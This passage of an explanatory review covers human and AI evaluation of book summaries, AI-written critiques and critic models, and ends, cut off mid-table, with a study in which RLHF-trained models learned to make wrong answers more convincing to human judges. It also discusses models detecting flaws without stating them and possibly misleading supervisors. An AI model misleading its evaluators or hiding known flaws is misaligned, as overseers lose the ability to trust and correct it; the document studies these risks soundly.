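OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) explains that as models take on more complex tasks, people will find the outputs harder to judge and may miss subtle problems. The alignment team used novels to study this difficulty because someone can still check a summary by reading the book.

### Summaries of summaries

The researchers used task decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller ones whose answers help a person do or judge the larger one. A program first cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, preferably at chapter breaks or other gaps in the text. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. Its input also includes its summaries of the preceding passages, which provide some context from earlier in the story.

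The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the result in at most 192 tokens. This repeats, usually with up to eight summaries at a time, until only one is left. An average book had about 200 passages and about 20 second-level summaries, and reached its final summary after four rounds. Each round was meant to shorten the text by a factor of 5 to 10. The same model wrote every summary, because summarizing a list of summaries is much like summarizing a passage.

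*Romeo and Juliet* is shorter than a novel but still took three rounds. The word counts below come from Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, a short write-up of the project. The last column gives the average number of words a labeler would have to read to check one summary at each level.

| Level | Number of texts | Total words | Source words per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The play | 72 passages | 25,433 | – |
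| First summaries | 72 | 5,809 | about 350 |
| Second summaries | 7 | 692 | about 830 |
| Final summary | 1 | 116 | 692 |

To check the final summary against its own input, a labeler reads 692 words instead of the play's 25,433. But checking every step would mean reading the play and both layers of summaries, about 32,000 words in all. The method saves time in training a summarizer only because labelers check a sample of the steps, so it doesn't offer a quick way to make sure that one particular summary is right.

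### Training on single steps

To collect a label, the researchers picked one step in one book and had their best existing models produce the input for it. Labelers then either wrote a summary of that input or compared two that a model had written. The rest of the procedure followed the Reddit experiment. The models came from the GPT-3 family, and the largest had 175 billion parameters.

Labelers judged coverage, accuracy and coherence. At the higher levels they also considered whether a summary described larger themes instead of listing events. To avoid the 2020 bias toward longer summaries, the researchers told labelers to choose the summary that made better use of its length. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings.

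The researchers first trained the model on the opening passages of books, since the higher steps need decent summaries as input. They then added the one second-level summary above those passages, and only later sampled steps from the whole book. A model trained only on the first two stages, which covered just the opening section of each book, summarized whole books about as well as one trained on every level.

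More training on the higher levels was disappointing, and the last large model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues never found the cause. One explanation they suggested is that labelers agreed with each other less when the input summaries were less coherent. If a model writes muddled summaries at the lowest level, people judge the levels above less reliably.

### What an hour of judging buys

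The book project provided the baseline that was missing in 2020, because the same trained labelers produced the demonstrations and the comparisons. The researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter model on opening passages, using different mixtures of this data.

With three comparisons per reading, each comparison took about 1.8 minutes in practice, while a demonstration took 6.5 minutes. The hours in the table are calculated from those two figures.

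| Training data | Labeler hours | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | about 1,080 | – |
| 5,000 demonstrations, 5,000 comparisons | about 690 | about the same as 10,000 demonstrations |
| 20,000 demonstrations | about 2,170 | – |
| 10,000 demonstrations, 10,000 comparisons | about 1,380 | significantly better than 20,000 demonstrations |

After the first 5,000 demonstrations, another 5,000 labels helped about equally whether they were demonstrations or comparisons. After 10,000, when extra demonstrations were bringing diminishing returns, comparisons helped more. In both cases, combining demonstrations with comparisons took about 36% fewer hours than using demonstrations alone.

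This is the best evidence so far that people's time is better spent judging summaries than writing them, at least once a model can already write a passable one. It also counters the concern that a comparison teaches too little because it carries less than one bit of information. But the passages were short, taking 2.5 minutes to read. Wu and colleagues found a similar speed advantage at every level of the tree, where the inputs were also short, but could not afford to test it on whole books.

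### Readers who knew the books

The final evaluation required people to read the books. The researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. When they compared model-written summaries, the two agreed on which was better nearly 80% of the time.

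Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and just over 15% scored a 5. On average, the model's summaries were far worse than people's. The largest models trained with reinforcement learning on comparisons clearly beat models of the same size that had only imitated demonstrations.

One of the weaker summaries was of *In an Instant*, a novel about a girl named Finn who dies in a crash and watches over the survivors as a ghost. The model wrote that the crash killed Finn's best friend, Mo, who in fact survives and investigates what happened. Two paragraphs later, the summary describes Mo at a wedding, sending someone to dance with her mother. Labelers gave this summary 2 out of 7 overall and 1.5 for accuracy. They reported mix-ups between characters more often than any other problem. Sometimes the model gave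 a protagonist the name of a minor character or even of the author.

They also complained that many summaries missed the essence of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency, although the best of the main model's six opened with his election. The researchers had produced different versions by changing where the program cut the text, and found that this alone changed the summaries significantly. Even accurate summaries often read like a list of events.

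### When every step passes

Full-book summaries got significantly lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, partly because errors accumulate. If each of four rounds keeps an important point 90% of the time, the point reaches the final summary only 66% of the time, even though a labeler checking any one round would find that round's summaries fairly good.

Labelers above the bottom level also can't correct errors made below. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The passage the model saw didn't make this clear, so it wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeler at the next level reads only that summary. Under the task's rules, the labeler should judge a new summary accurate if it repeats the proposal and mistaken if it correctly mentions a dance.

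Even if labelers judge every step correctly, the summary of the whole book might miss something important. Suppose a novel hints at growing resentment between two sisters in one sentence of every tenth passage. Each hint is too small to deserve space in a short summary of its passage, so labelers are right to prefer summaries that omit it. The second-level summaries are written from those summaries, so they leave out the resentment, though it may be what the book is about. Clues in mystery novels can get lost the same way, because they look unimportant until the end.

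Wu and colleagues checked whether the model's final summaries answered 100 questions about books and film scripts. They found clear answers to 10, and partial or inferable answers to another 12. They then repeated the whole procedure for each question, telling the model at every step to answer it if it could, and found clear answers to 29 and partial ones to 8. Some of the failures were not the model's fault, since a substantial share of the questions seemed to be paired with the wrong text. Still, the model could often find a detail in the book that it had left out when it wasn't given the question.

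The researchers would have preferred to let labelers consult the original text when judging higher-level summaries, with the lower summaries only as an aid. They decided against it because GPT-3's context window held only 2,048 tokens and because it would have made the labelers' job harder. The tree of summaries helps a person trace a suspicious claim to its source passage. Omissions are harder to trace because the final summary contains no claim to start from. A labeler can look for a missing detail in the lower summaries, but if the first summary left it out, the labeler can find it only by reading the book.

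In the Alignment Forum discussion *Summarizing Books with Human Feedback (recursive GPT-3)*, a commenter writing as a member of the project defended it as a first experiment. Its main attraction was that human work need not grow in proportion to the length of the book. The commenter expected the method to produce worse summaries than training a model on whole texts, and thought the team should probably have tried a more flexible way of dividing the task from the start. For example, when an unfamiliar character appears in chapter two, the model could query a second model that has read chapter one to find out who it is.

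The commenter thought that without better decompositions, developers would fall back on measurable results. If a plan is too large for people to understand, developers can't judge whether it looks good before it is carried out, so they will instead reward plans that scored well afterward. That brings back the problem of training against an imperfect score.

### Judging a summary without reading the book

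Some faults are visible in the summary itself. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, hired four people with proofreading experience to look for such faults in GPT-4's book summaries without reading the books. They highlighted every confusing phrase and wrote the question it raised. When a summary said that "a mysterious man" had introduced the hero to a new belief, the proofreader asked who he was.

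The 100 books were all recent, because models have often memorized classics along with published summaries of them. GPT-4 summarized each book in two ways. The first, a simplified version of the 2021 method, merged summaries level by level. The second went through the book in order, updating a single running summary. Each summary took about half an hour to check, and the whole job cost $3,000 and took about 100 hours.

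The proofreaders marked 353 problems in the merged summaries and 840 in the running ones. The most common problems were omissions, such as a character without an introduction or an action without a motive. The merged summaries had fewer problems of every kind except contradictions, but they also had less detail, so the proofreaders sometimes preferred the running summaries. People's overall preferences were highly subjective and did not correspond to the number of problems.

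Chang and colleagues then gave a language model examples of eight kinds of problem and had it check summaries sentence by sentence. The score is

BooookScore = (sentences with no problem) / (all sentences).

The proofreaders reviewed complaints about summaries they had not marked themselves. They accepted 79.7% of those from other proofreaders and 78.2% of the model's. A model can therefore do this job about as precisely as the hired proofreaders, and the researchers estimated that it saved them $15,000 and 500 hours on later experiments. But they measured only how many complaints were justified, not how many problems went unnoticed.

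Judging a summary without reading the book saves time, but the reader cannot detect a false statement that fits the rest of the summary. The reader will also notice only some omissions, such as a mysterious man who is mentioned but never explained, and will not notice if the summary leaves out the heroine's sister altogether.

### Asking people who have already read it

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) made it cheaper to judge summaries against the books by recruiting 14 people who had recently read new novels for pleasure, so nobody had to be paid for the reading. Five models summarized each of 26 books, which averaged about 121,000 tokens, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. For each claim, a reader decided whether the book supported it, gave a reason, and quoted evidence where possible.

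Readers were paid $200 to judge the five summaries of one book, which took them about 11 hours on average, or more than two hours per summary and about five and a half minutes per claim. The labelers in 2021 needed a little over an hour to write a summary of a book they had just read. The two times aren't directly comparable, because the summaries differed in length and the readers had to find quotations and explain their judgments, which a quick comparison doesn't require. Still, careful checking can take longer than writing, even when the judge already knows the book.

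The table shows how the readers rated the claims and how often they complained of omissions in their general comments on a summary. The remaining claims were only partly supported or impossible to verify.

| Model | Faithful claims | Unfaithful claims | Summaries with omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 2.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 4.6% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 7.6% | 81% |
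| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 11.3% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 11.5% | 65% |

The best model made about one plainly false claim for every two summaries, and the worst made about three per summary. Readers doubted at least one claim in 125 of the 130 summaries. Omissions were much harder to avoid than false statements. Depending on the model, 33% to 65% of summaries left out key events.

Reading more of the book at once reduced some problems but not others. Claude 3 Opus read up to 180,000 tokens at a time and GPT-4 Turbo up to 100,000, while the other three models read about 2,000. The two that read large chunks put fewer events in the wrong order. But GPT-4 Turbo drew more complaints about omissions than GPT-4, so cutting up the text can't be the only reason models leave things out. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries overemphasized the ending, whereas labelers in 2021 complained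 that OpenAI's model focused on earlier material.

Refuting about half of the false claims required indirect reasoning. In one summary, a character's mother discovers a theft and confronts the thief, and the reader rejected this claim because the confrontation never happens. Someone who has read the book knows this at once, but no single passage proves it, so finding evidence would mean going through the whole text.

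### Models as judges of whole books

Kim and colleagues next tested whether models could replace the readers. They took 723 claims about seven of the books, 654 of them faithful and 69 unfaithful. A judge that accepted every claim would be right 90% of the time but catch no errors, so they reported F1, which combines precision and recall, for the unfaithful claims alone.

| Judge | What it could read | F1 on unfaithful claims |
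|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Only the claim | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Passages found by keyword search | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations chosen by the human reader | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The whole book | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | The whole book | 0.58 |

Flagging every claim as false would score 0.17. A judge that caught 40 of the 69 false claims and wrongly rejected 29 true ones would score 0.58. That is too unreliable to train against, and giving the model an entire book for each claim was also expensive. The poor result with the readers' quotations fits one reader's remark that the only accurate citation for a general claim would be the whole book.

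Because so few of these claims were false, the test provides little information about any one summarizer. NoCha, a benchmark about recent novels, avoids this imbalance with 1,001 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. A model gets credit only if it labels both correctly, so random guessing scores 25% on average and calling every claim true scores zero.

### Newer models

Text no longer has to be split up before a model can summarize it. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which can each read a million tokens, enough for a book of close to 600,000. It compared summaries the models wrote from the full text with ones they wrote from memory, given only the title and author. The same two models then judged the summaries, so the researchers could check whether each favored its own. People still read at the same speed as in 2021, so much of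 the newer evidence on long summaries relies on models to judge them.

*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reported faithfulness scores between 0.15 and 0.67 for book-length summaries, much lower than for short texts. GPT-4o did best. Statements unrelated to any of a book's key facts were the most likely to be invented. These scores can't be compared with the readers' percentages from 2024 because the two projects divided and graded the summaries differently.

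*LongNovel* (2026), the most recent test of the judges themselves, used parts of 29 Chinese novels and chapters from English books, ranging from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Each judge received a text and one summary and had to decide whether the summary contained errors, as half of the summaries did. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries that a judge caught and the share of sound ones that it passed, so guessing gives 0.50.

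| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for this task | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Most judges did worse on the longer texts. The best one did not, but it still misjudged about one summary in six. There were only 100 summaries at the longest length, so the margins of error are wide, from 0.75 to 0.90 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 0.65 to 0.82 for GPT-5.2. Stronger models now exist and may do better.

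The small Qwen model trained only on texts of up to about 32,000 tokens but still did better at 100,000, which suggests that a fairly small model can learn to judge long summaries. But the training and test errors came from the same two sources: real mistakes by other models, and errors that language models had deliberately planted in good summaries. A judge may learn to recognize planted errors without getting much better at finding natural ones. When trained without the planted errors, the same model reached only 0.58 on the shortest texts and 0.71 on the longest.

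Many of the judges' mistakes were false alarms. They flagged sentences that only reworded the book or left out a minor detail, and sometimes proposed a correction identical to the original sentence. The researchers also tried splitting each summary into pieces and checking each piece against the most relevant parts of the text. A summary passed only if all its pieces did. At 100,000 tokens, this made almost no difference to GPT-5.2's score but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 0.67 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Splitting is risky when the judge makes frequent mistakes. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of accurate pieces has only a 36% chance of passing a perfect summary split into 20 pieces.

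A majority vote of three models did no better than the best one alone. People helped check the test set, and two annotators who reviewed 204 of its summaries agreed closely about which contained errors. But their task was easier than the models' because they saw each faulty summary next to a sound one, while the models judged one summary at a time. *LongNovel* therefore can't show how far the models fall short of a careful reader. It also measures only whether a summary is true to the text, so a summary that omits the point of a novel can pass.

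*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) returns to human raters, but covers summaries in general rather than book summaries specifically. The raters scored summaries written by people and by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 5. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, and the gap was larger when people wrote new summaries for the study. On coherence, GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries. A rater can judge coherence from the summary alone, but needs the source to judge informativeness and faithfulness. Judges who skip the book to save time will therefore tend to choose the model's summary because it reads better.

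## Critiques of summaries, 2022: helping people find flaws

A reader may have to go back through the whole source to find a false claim in a summary. Checking is much quicker if someone has already pointed out which claim is false and why. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to write such comments, called critiques, for people judging summaries. The book project had instead reduced how much judges had to read.

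### Summaries that answer a question

The task was topic-based summarization, or summarizing what a passage says about one question. One passage was a story about a quiet king who does every job himself, and the question was about its setting. The model answered that it was a medieval kingdom, but the story ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve", so the critique was that the answer should mention the video game.

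Labelers wrote more than 6,000 questions and answers about some 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. The questions were meant to require more than a keyword search. Most passages also came with a question they didn't address, whose correct answer was a blank. The researchers started with ordinary summaries and question answering, then switched to this task because they thought explanations were more interesting to critique than short answers, and a topic-based summary is largely its own explanation.

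Labelers then rated the model's answers and listed the flaws in each. Each critique had to make one specific point. Labelers marked its severity on a four-step scale from minor to critical, with each step meant to be about twice as serious as the one before. In a later round, the model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of an answer and labelers marked the helpful ones. The training data included about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgments of helpfulness.

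The model learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning. A single model learned to write answers, to say whether an answer had a flaw, to write critiques, and to judge whether a critique was helpful. For the yes-or-no tasks, the researchers turned its output into a score:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

### Judging with and without help

For the trial, the researchers used passages of roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens, longer than most training passages. Each question had three answers. The model wrote one, and a labeler wrote both an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Six other labelers, who had not seen the passage, each listed as many flaws as they could in one answer. Three worked alone, while the other three also saw up to eight critiques by the model, sorted by its own helpfulness score, and could adopt any of them with a click.

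Labelers who saw the model's list of possible flaws found about 50% more flaws than labelers who didn't, and they found more in all three kinds of answer. They took most of these flaws from the list and edited only 15% of the ones they took.

This could have happened because people were accepting bad critiques. The misleading answers made it possible to check this, since their writers knew what was wrong with them. Those writers recorded whether each labeler had found the planted flaw and whether the other critiques were valid.

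| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written answers in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written answers, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading answers | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques of misleading answers that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The share of valid critiques hardly changed, so most of the extra flaws were real. This is the strongest result in the paper. Each figure for planted flaws has a standard error of five points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point difference. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

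One misleading answer said that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents crimes by judges, where the honest answer said the police. The labeler without help complained about two omissions but missed the false claim, which the labeler with help caught by adopting a critique that identified it.

Most of the additional flaws were minor, and most were omissions, but labelers also found more major and critical ones. The critiques didn't save labelers much time. In an earlier test, labelers took 6.3 minutes per answer whether they saw eight critiques or none, but they found 1.31 flaws with the critiques and 0.74 without. With four critiques, they took 5.8 minutes and found 1.06 flaws.

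### Larger models write better critiques and harder answers

Larger models should be better at spotting mistakes, but they may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different capability. Labelers found no flaw in over 30% of the best models' answers, compared with under 15% of the worst models'. Even when labelers did find a flaw, other models had more trouble writing a helpful critique if the answer came from a stronger model.

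The larger models were still better at critiquing their own answers. Their critiques improved faster than their answers became harder to critique, which is encouraging for a method that relies on a model to point out its own errors. The researchers warned that this trend might not be fundamental and might disappear if models were trained with reinforcement learning to produce both the answers and the critiques. The trend was also less clear on their other tasks. Even the best model's critiques were considerably less helpful than those written by people.

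Larger models could also use their critiques to rewrite their answers, while small models gained little or nothing from doing so. But generating eight rewrites without critiques and keeping the best may have worked even better.

### Writing, detecting and explaining

A model might write a flawed summary and detect that it is flawed, yet be unable to say what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well models generate answers, discriminate good answers from bad ones, and critique answers.

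They put all three on the same scale by measuring how much each kind of judgment improves the model's answers:

- For generation, the model writes one answer.
- For discrimination, it writes two, and the researchers keep the one that its own score rates as less likely to be flawed.
- For critiquing, it writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether the critiques are valid and how serious they are, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious flaw.

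One way to measure the improvement is to compare the answer they keep with one of the two picked at random. Half the time, these are the same answer, which counts as a tie. Otherwise the kept answer wins if the judgment was correct, so

win rate = 1/4 + (accuracy of the choice) / 2.

Guessing gives a win rate of 50%, and perfect judgment gives 75%. If discrimination picks the better answer 70% of the time, its win rate is 60%. If critiques lead to the better answer 60% of the time, their win rate is 55%, and the gap between discrimination and critique is five percentage points.

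Both discrimination and critiquing consistently improved on generation, except when a model couldn't do the task at all. This is evidence of an evaluation–generation gap within a single model, at least for choosing between two of its own answers.

The researchers also compared discrimination with critiquing on puzzles and tests where a program could check every answer and critique. In 3-SAT, for example, the model has to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds.

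| Task | What a critique has to do | Which ability did better |
|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summaries | Describe a real flaw | Discrimination |
| 3-SAT | Name a condition that fails | Discrimination |
| Adding six-digit numbers | Name a wrong digit and correct it | Critiquing |
| Reading comprehension | Name a wrong answer and correct it | Critiquing |

On summaries, models of every size were better at discrimination than at critiquing, by about the same amount. In an appendix, the researchers also tested whether the model could tell honest answers from misleading ones. The model's direct score was better at this than a score based on its most helpful critique, however many critiques it wrote.

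The comparison with discrimination gives critiquing an advantage, because a person checks each critique, so a model can suggest a flaw it has little evidence for and leave the person to decide. Saunders and colleagues suspected that this explained why critiquing did better on the easier tasks. Discrimination still did better on summaries, so the real difference there may be larger than the one they measured.

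The difference doesn't prove that the model had identified a specific flaw and failed to mention it. The researchers point out that a model might learn to recognize a careless labeler's writing style and predict a flaw without finding one. People can similarly tell that a smile in a photograph looks forced without being able to say why.

### When a model detects a flaw but doesn't state it

In theory, critiques let people judge work that they could not judge alone. An answer is good if no valid critique of it exists, much as a chess move is good if the opponent cannot refute it. A person then only has to recognize a valid critique when shown one. But the critic has to find the flaw and explain it in a way the person can check.

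Suppose a summary of a long report reverses the report's main finding. The model gives the summary a high probability of being flawed, but its critiques mention only a missing date and an awkward sentence. A labeler who relies on the critiques approves the summary, and training then rewards the model for writing it. If this happens often, training will favor errors that the critiques don't mention.

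Developers could train on the flaw score instead of the critiques. But a person can't check a bare probability against the source, and the score comes from labels by people who miss flaws.

Critiques can sometimes reveal flaws that a model couldn't learn to detect from people's labels. If nobody knows about a certain kind of security hole, no labeler will mark code as flawed for containing it. A critic could still describe the hole, and a programmer could confirm that it exists.

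The problem is most serious if a model is trying to mislead the people supervising it, a possibility that OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) raises. The model was better at detecting flaws than at explaining them, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it withheld flaws deliberately.

### More flaws found, but not clearly better verdicts

The researchers were optimistic about critiques, and a former colleague of the team wrote in an Alignment Forum post, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, that AI help with noticing subtle problems was a critical step in the most realistic plans for aligning powerful systems. But a person needed only about ten minutes to judge one of these summaries, so the trial provides little evidence about work that people cannot judge alone. It does show that people miss many flaws in ordinary reading, even on an easy task.

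RLHF also depends on labelers' choices between outputs rather than on lists of flaws. Saunders and colleagues had first tested whether critiques improved those choices, treating the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Human-written critiques made individual labelers significantly more accurate. The model's critiques made them faster but improved accuracy only slightly, within the range of noise. The researchers dropped this test because detecting an effect took too much labeling, and counted flaws instead.

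This is a serious weakness, because a labeler who finds three more trivial omissions in each of two summaries may still choose the wrong one. Even a correct critique doesn't guarantee a sensible rating. One misleading answer said that soldiers had come for a girl's mother, when they had come for her father. The assisted labeler adopted the model's correction and marked the error as critical, but then rated the answer 7 out of 7.

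The model had to produce critiques even when an answer was perfect, so some were bound to be trivial or wrong. When one answer used "principals" instead of "principles", all five critiques were about that word, and two suggested adding an "l" or an "a". Both got low helpfulness scores, but the score wasn't always reliable. For a summary of a family's history, a critique that the answer left out a father's opposition to a marriage scored 0.83 out of 1, but the labeler marked it as unhelpful.

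Labelers agreed on which of two critiques was more helpful only about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed on the answers. This undermines the assumption that critiques are easier to judge than summaries, though the comparison is rough because two critiques of the same summary can be equally good. The model had only been trained to imitate critiques by people, so it had no training in making false ones persuasive.

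### Critics for code, 2024

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to code and added reinforcement learning. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They were asked to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least one time in three. They then ranked several critiques of the code. Because they knew where a bug was, they could tell which critiques had caught it, which solved part of the problem of judging critiques.

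CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On bugs ChatGPT made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

Contractors preferred critiques that other contractors wrote with CriticGPT's help to those written by an unaided person 60% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes this as people with help outperforming people without it 60% of the time, but the figure doesn't measure how often reviewers reached the right verdict on the code. Teams of a person and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but made fewer false or petty complaints, so the person's main contribution was to filter the critic's output.

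Longer critiques caught more bugs and also invented more. The researchers controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × (number of code excerpts criticized).

A larger λ favors critiques that raise more problems. Nobody knew which value would produce the best training data, because finding out would have required repeating the whole training process for each one.

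McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a labeler had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second labeler rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly low ratings. CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, and false critiques may have persuaded the reviewers, so the difference isn't purely an improvement in accuracy.

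Critiques from an early critic made no significant difference in a direct test of whether they helped people reach the right verdict. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. The researchers suspected that the critiques did not help because the critic had only one attempt at each, while getting a correct solution to such hard problems had taken many attempts.

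Later researchers also questioned the 2022 way of measuring what a model can detect. They trained separate models, called discriminators, to judge whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A discriminator can miss flaws that a critic finds, so its score is not a reliable upper limit on what critiques could reveal.

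### Showing the evidence or the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested verdicts directly, using 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models that careful raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. Online workers were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

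The fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority verdict. Replacing its verdicts with the workers' on just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave separate groups of workers nine kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Accuracy improved significantly only for workers who saw the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. They were right 73.3% of the time. The paper gives 69.3% for workers without help, though its more detailed figures imply about 67%.

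| What workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing workers the AI's reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right, but it also led them to accept its mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that people "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. A critique resembles a verdict with reasons more than a quotation, so critiques may carry the same risk. Quotations are not a guaranteed solution, though. When Saunders and colleagues added them to critiques in 2022, labelers saved almost a minute but found no more flaws.

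With several workers per sentence, showing them quotations brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because many workers could have done the task before. In a later round, the accuracy of workers without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing workers the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

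### Doing better than simply trusting the model

People may do well with a model's help just by accepting whatever it says. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 online participants, who answered two-choice questions that were hard for non-experts. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. All participants could discuss the question with the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers.

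The arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but did not help overall. In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's longer answers by searching online, and half also received research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in its answers after searching, even the wrong ones. The guidance did not help overall either.

Arithmetic shows why beating the model is difficult. If it is right with probability m, a person who sometimes overrules it does better than one who always accepts its answer only when

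(1 − m) × (share of wrong answers rejected) > m × (share of right answers rejected).

When 75% of a model's answers are right, a person who wrongly rejects 10% of those has to catch more than 30% of the wrong answers to be worth consulting. When 95% are right, the same person would lose 9.5 percentage points of accuracy by rejecting right answers and could gain at most 5 by catching every wrong one. As models improve, a judge therefore has to reject a smaller share of right answers to be worth consulting.

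Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot had done better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who sent the chatbot more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the original success may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. That strategy works less well as models can supply more of the facts that people used to contribute. These experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so they don't show how well current models could help.

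Help can also make judges' ratings more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports an exercise in which four people rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement. If it did, a mistake in the critique could mislead all four in the same direction.

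## Long passages and code, 2024: training that made wrong answers more convincing

The labelers in Saunders and colleagues' trial missed more than half of the flaws that other people had planted, even with a model's critiques to help them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF would produce hard-to-spot errors that nobody had planted. People approved the models' answers more often after RLHF, although the answers were rarely better, and they accepted many more of the wrong ones. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the code and found that in one of the two tasks the model had rarely seen enough of the text to answer correctly. This makes the results weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they first seemed.

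### Two tasks with known answers

A summary can't be checked against a correct answer, so Wen and colleagues chose tasks with known answers. This let them compare approval, the share of outputs that people judged correct, with correctness, the share that were actually correct.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answer to each question. The researchers kept that answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of hard programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

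Both models had 7 billion parameters: Meta's Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. Each first learned by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with one of three rewards:

- a reward model for questions, trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments;
- a general reward model, also used for questions, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' replies;
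- for programs, a reward of 1 for passing the two easiest tests and 0 for failing either.

The reward for programs imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers. They had three minutes to read the model's argument and check it against the passage. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. The researchers dismissed applicants who did badly in a practice round and paid more for correct verdicts. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

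| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
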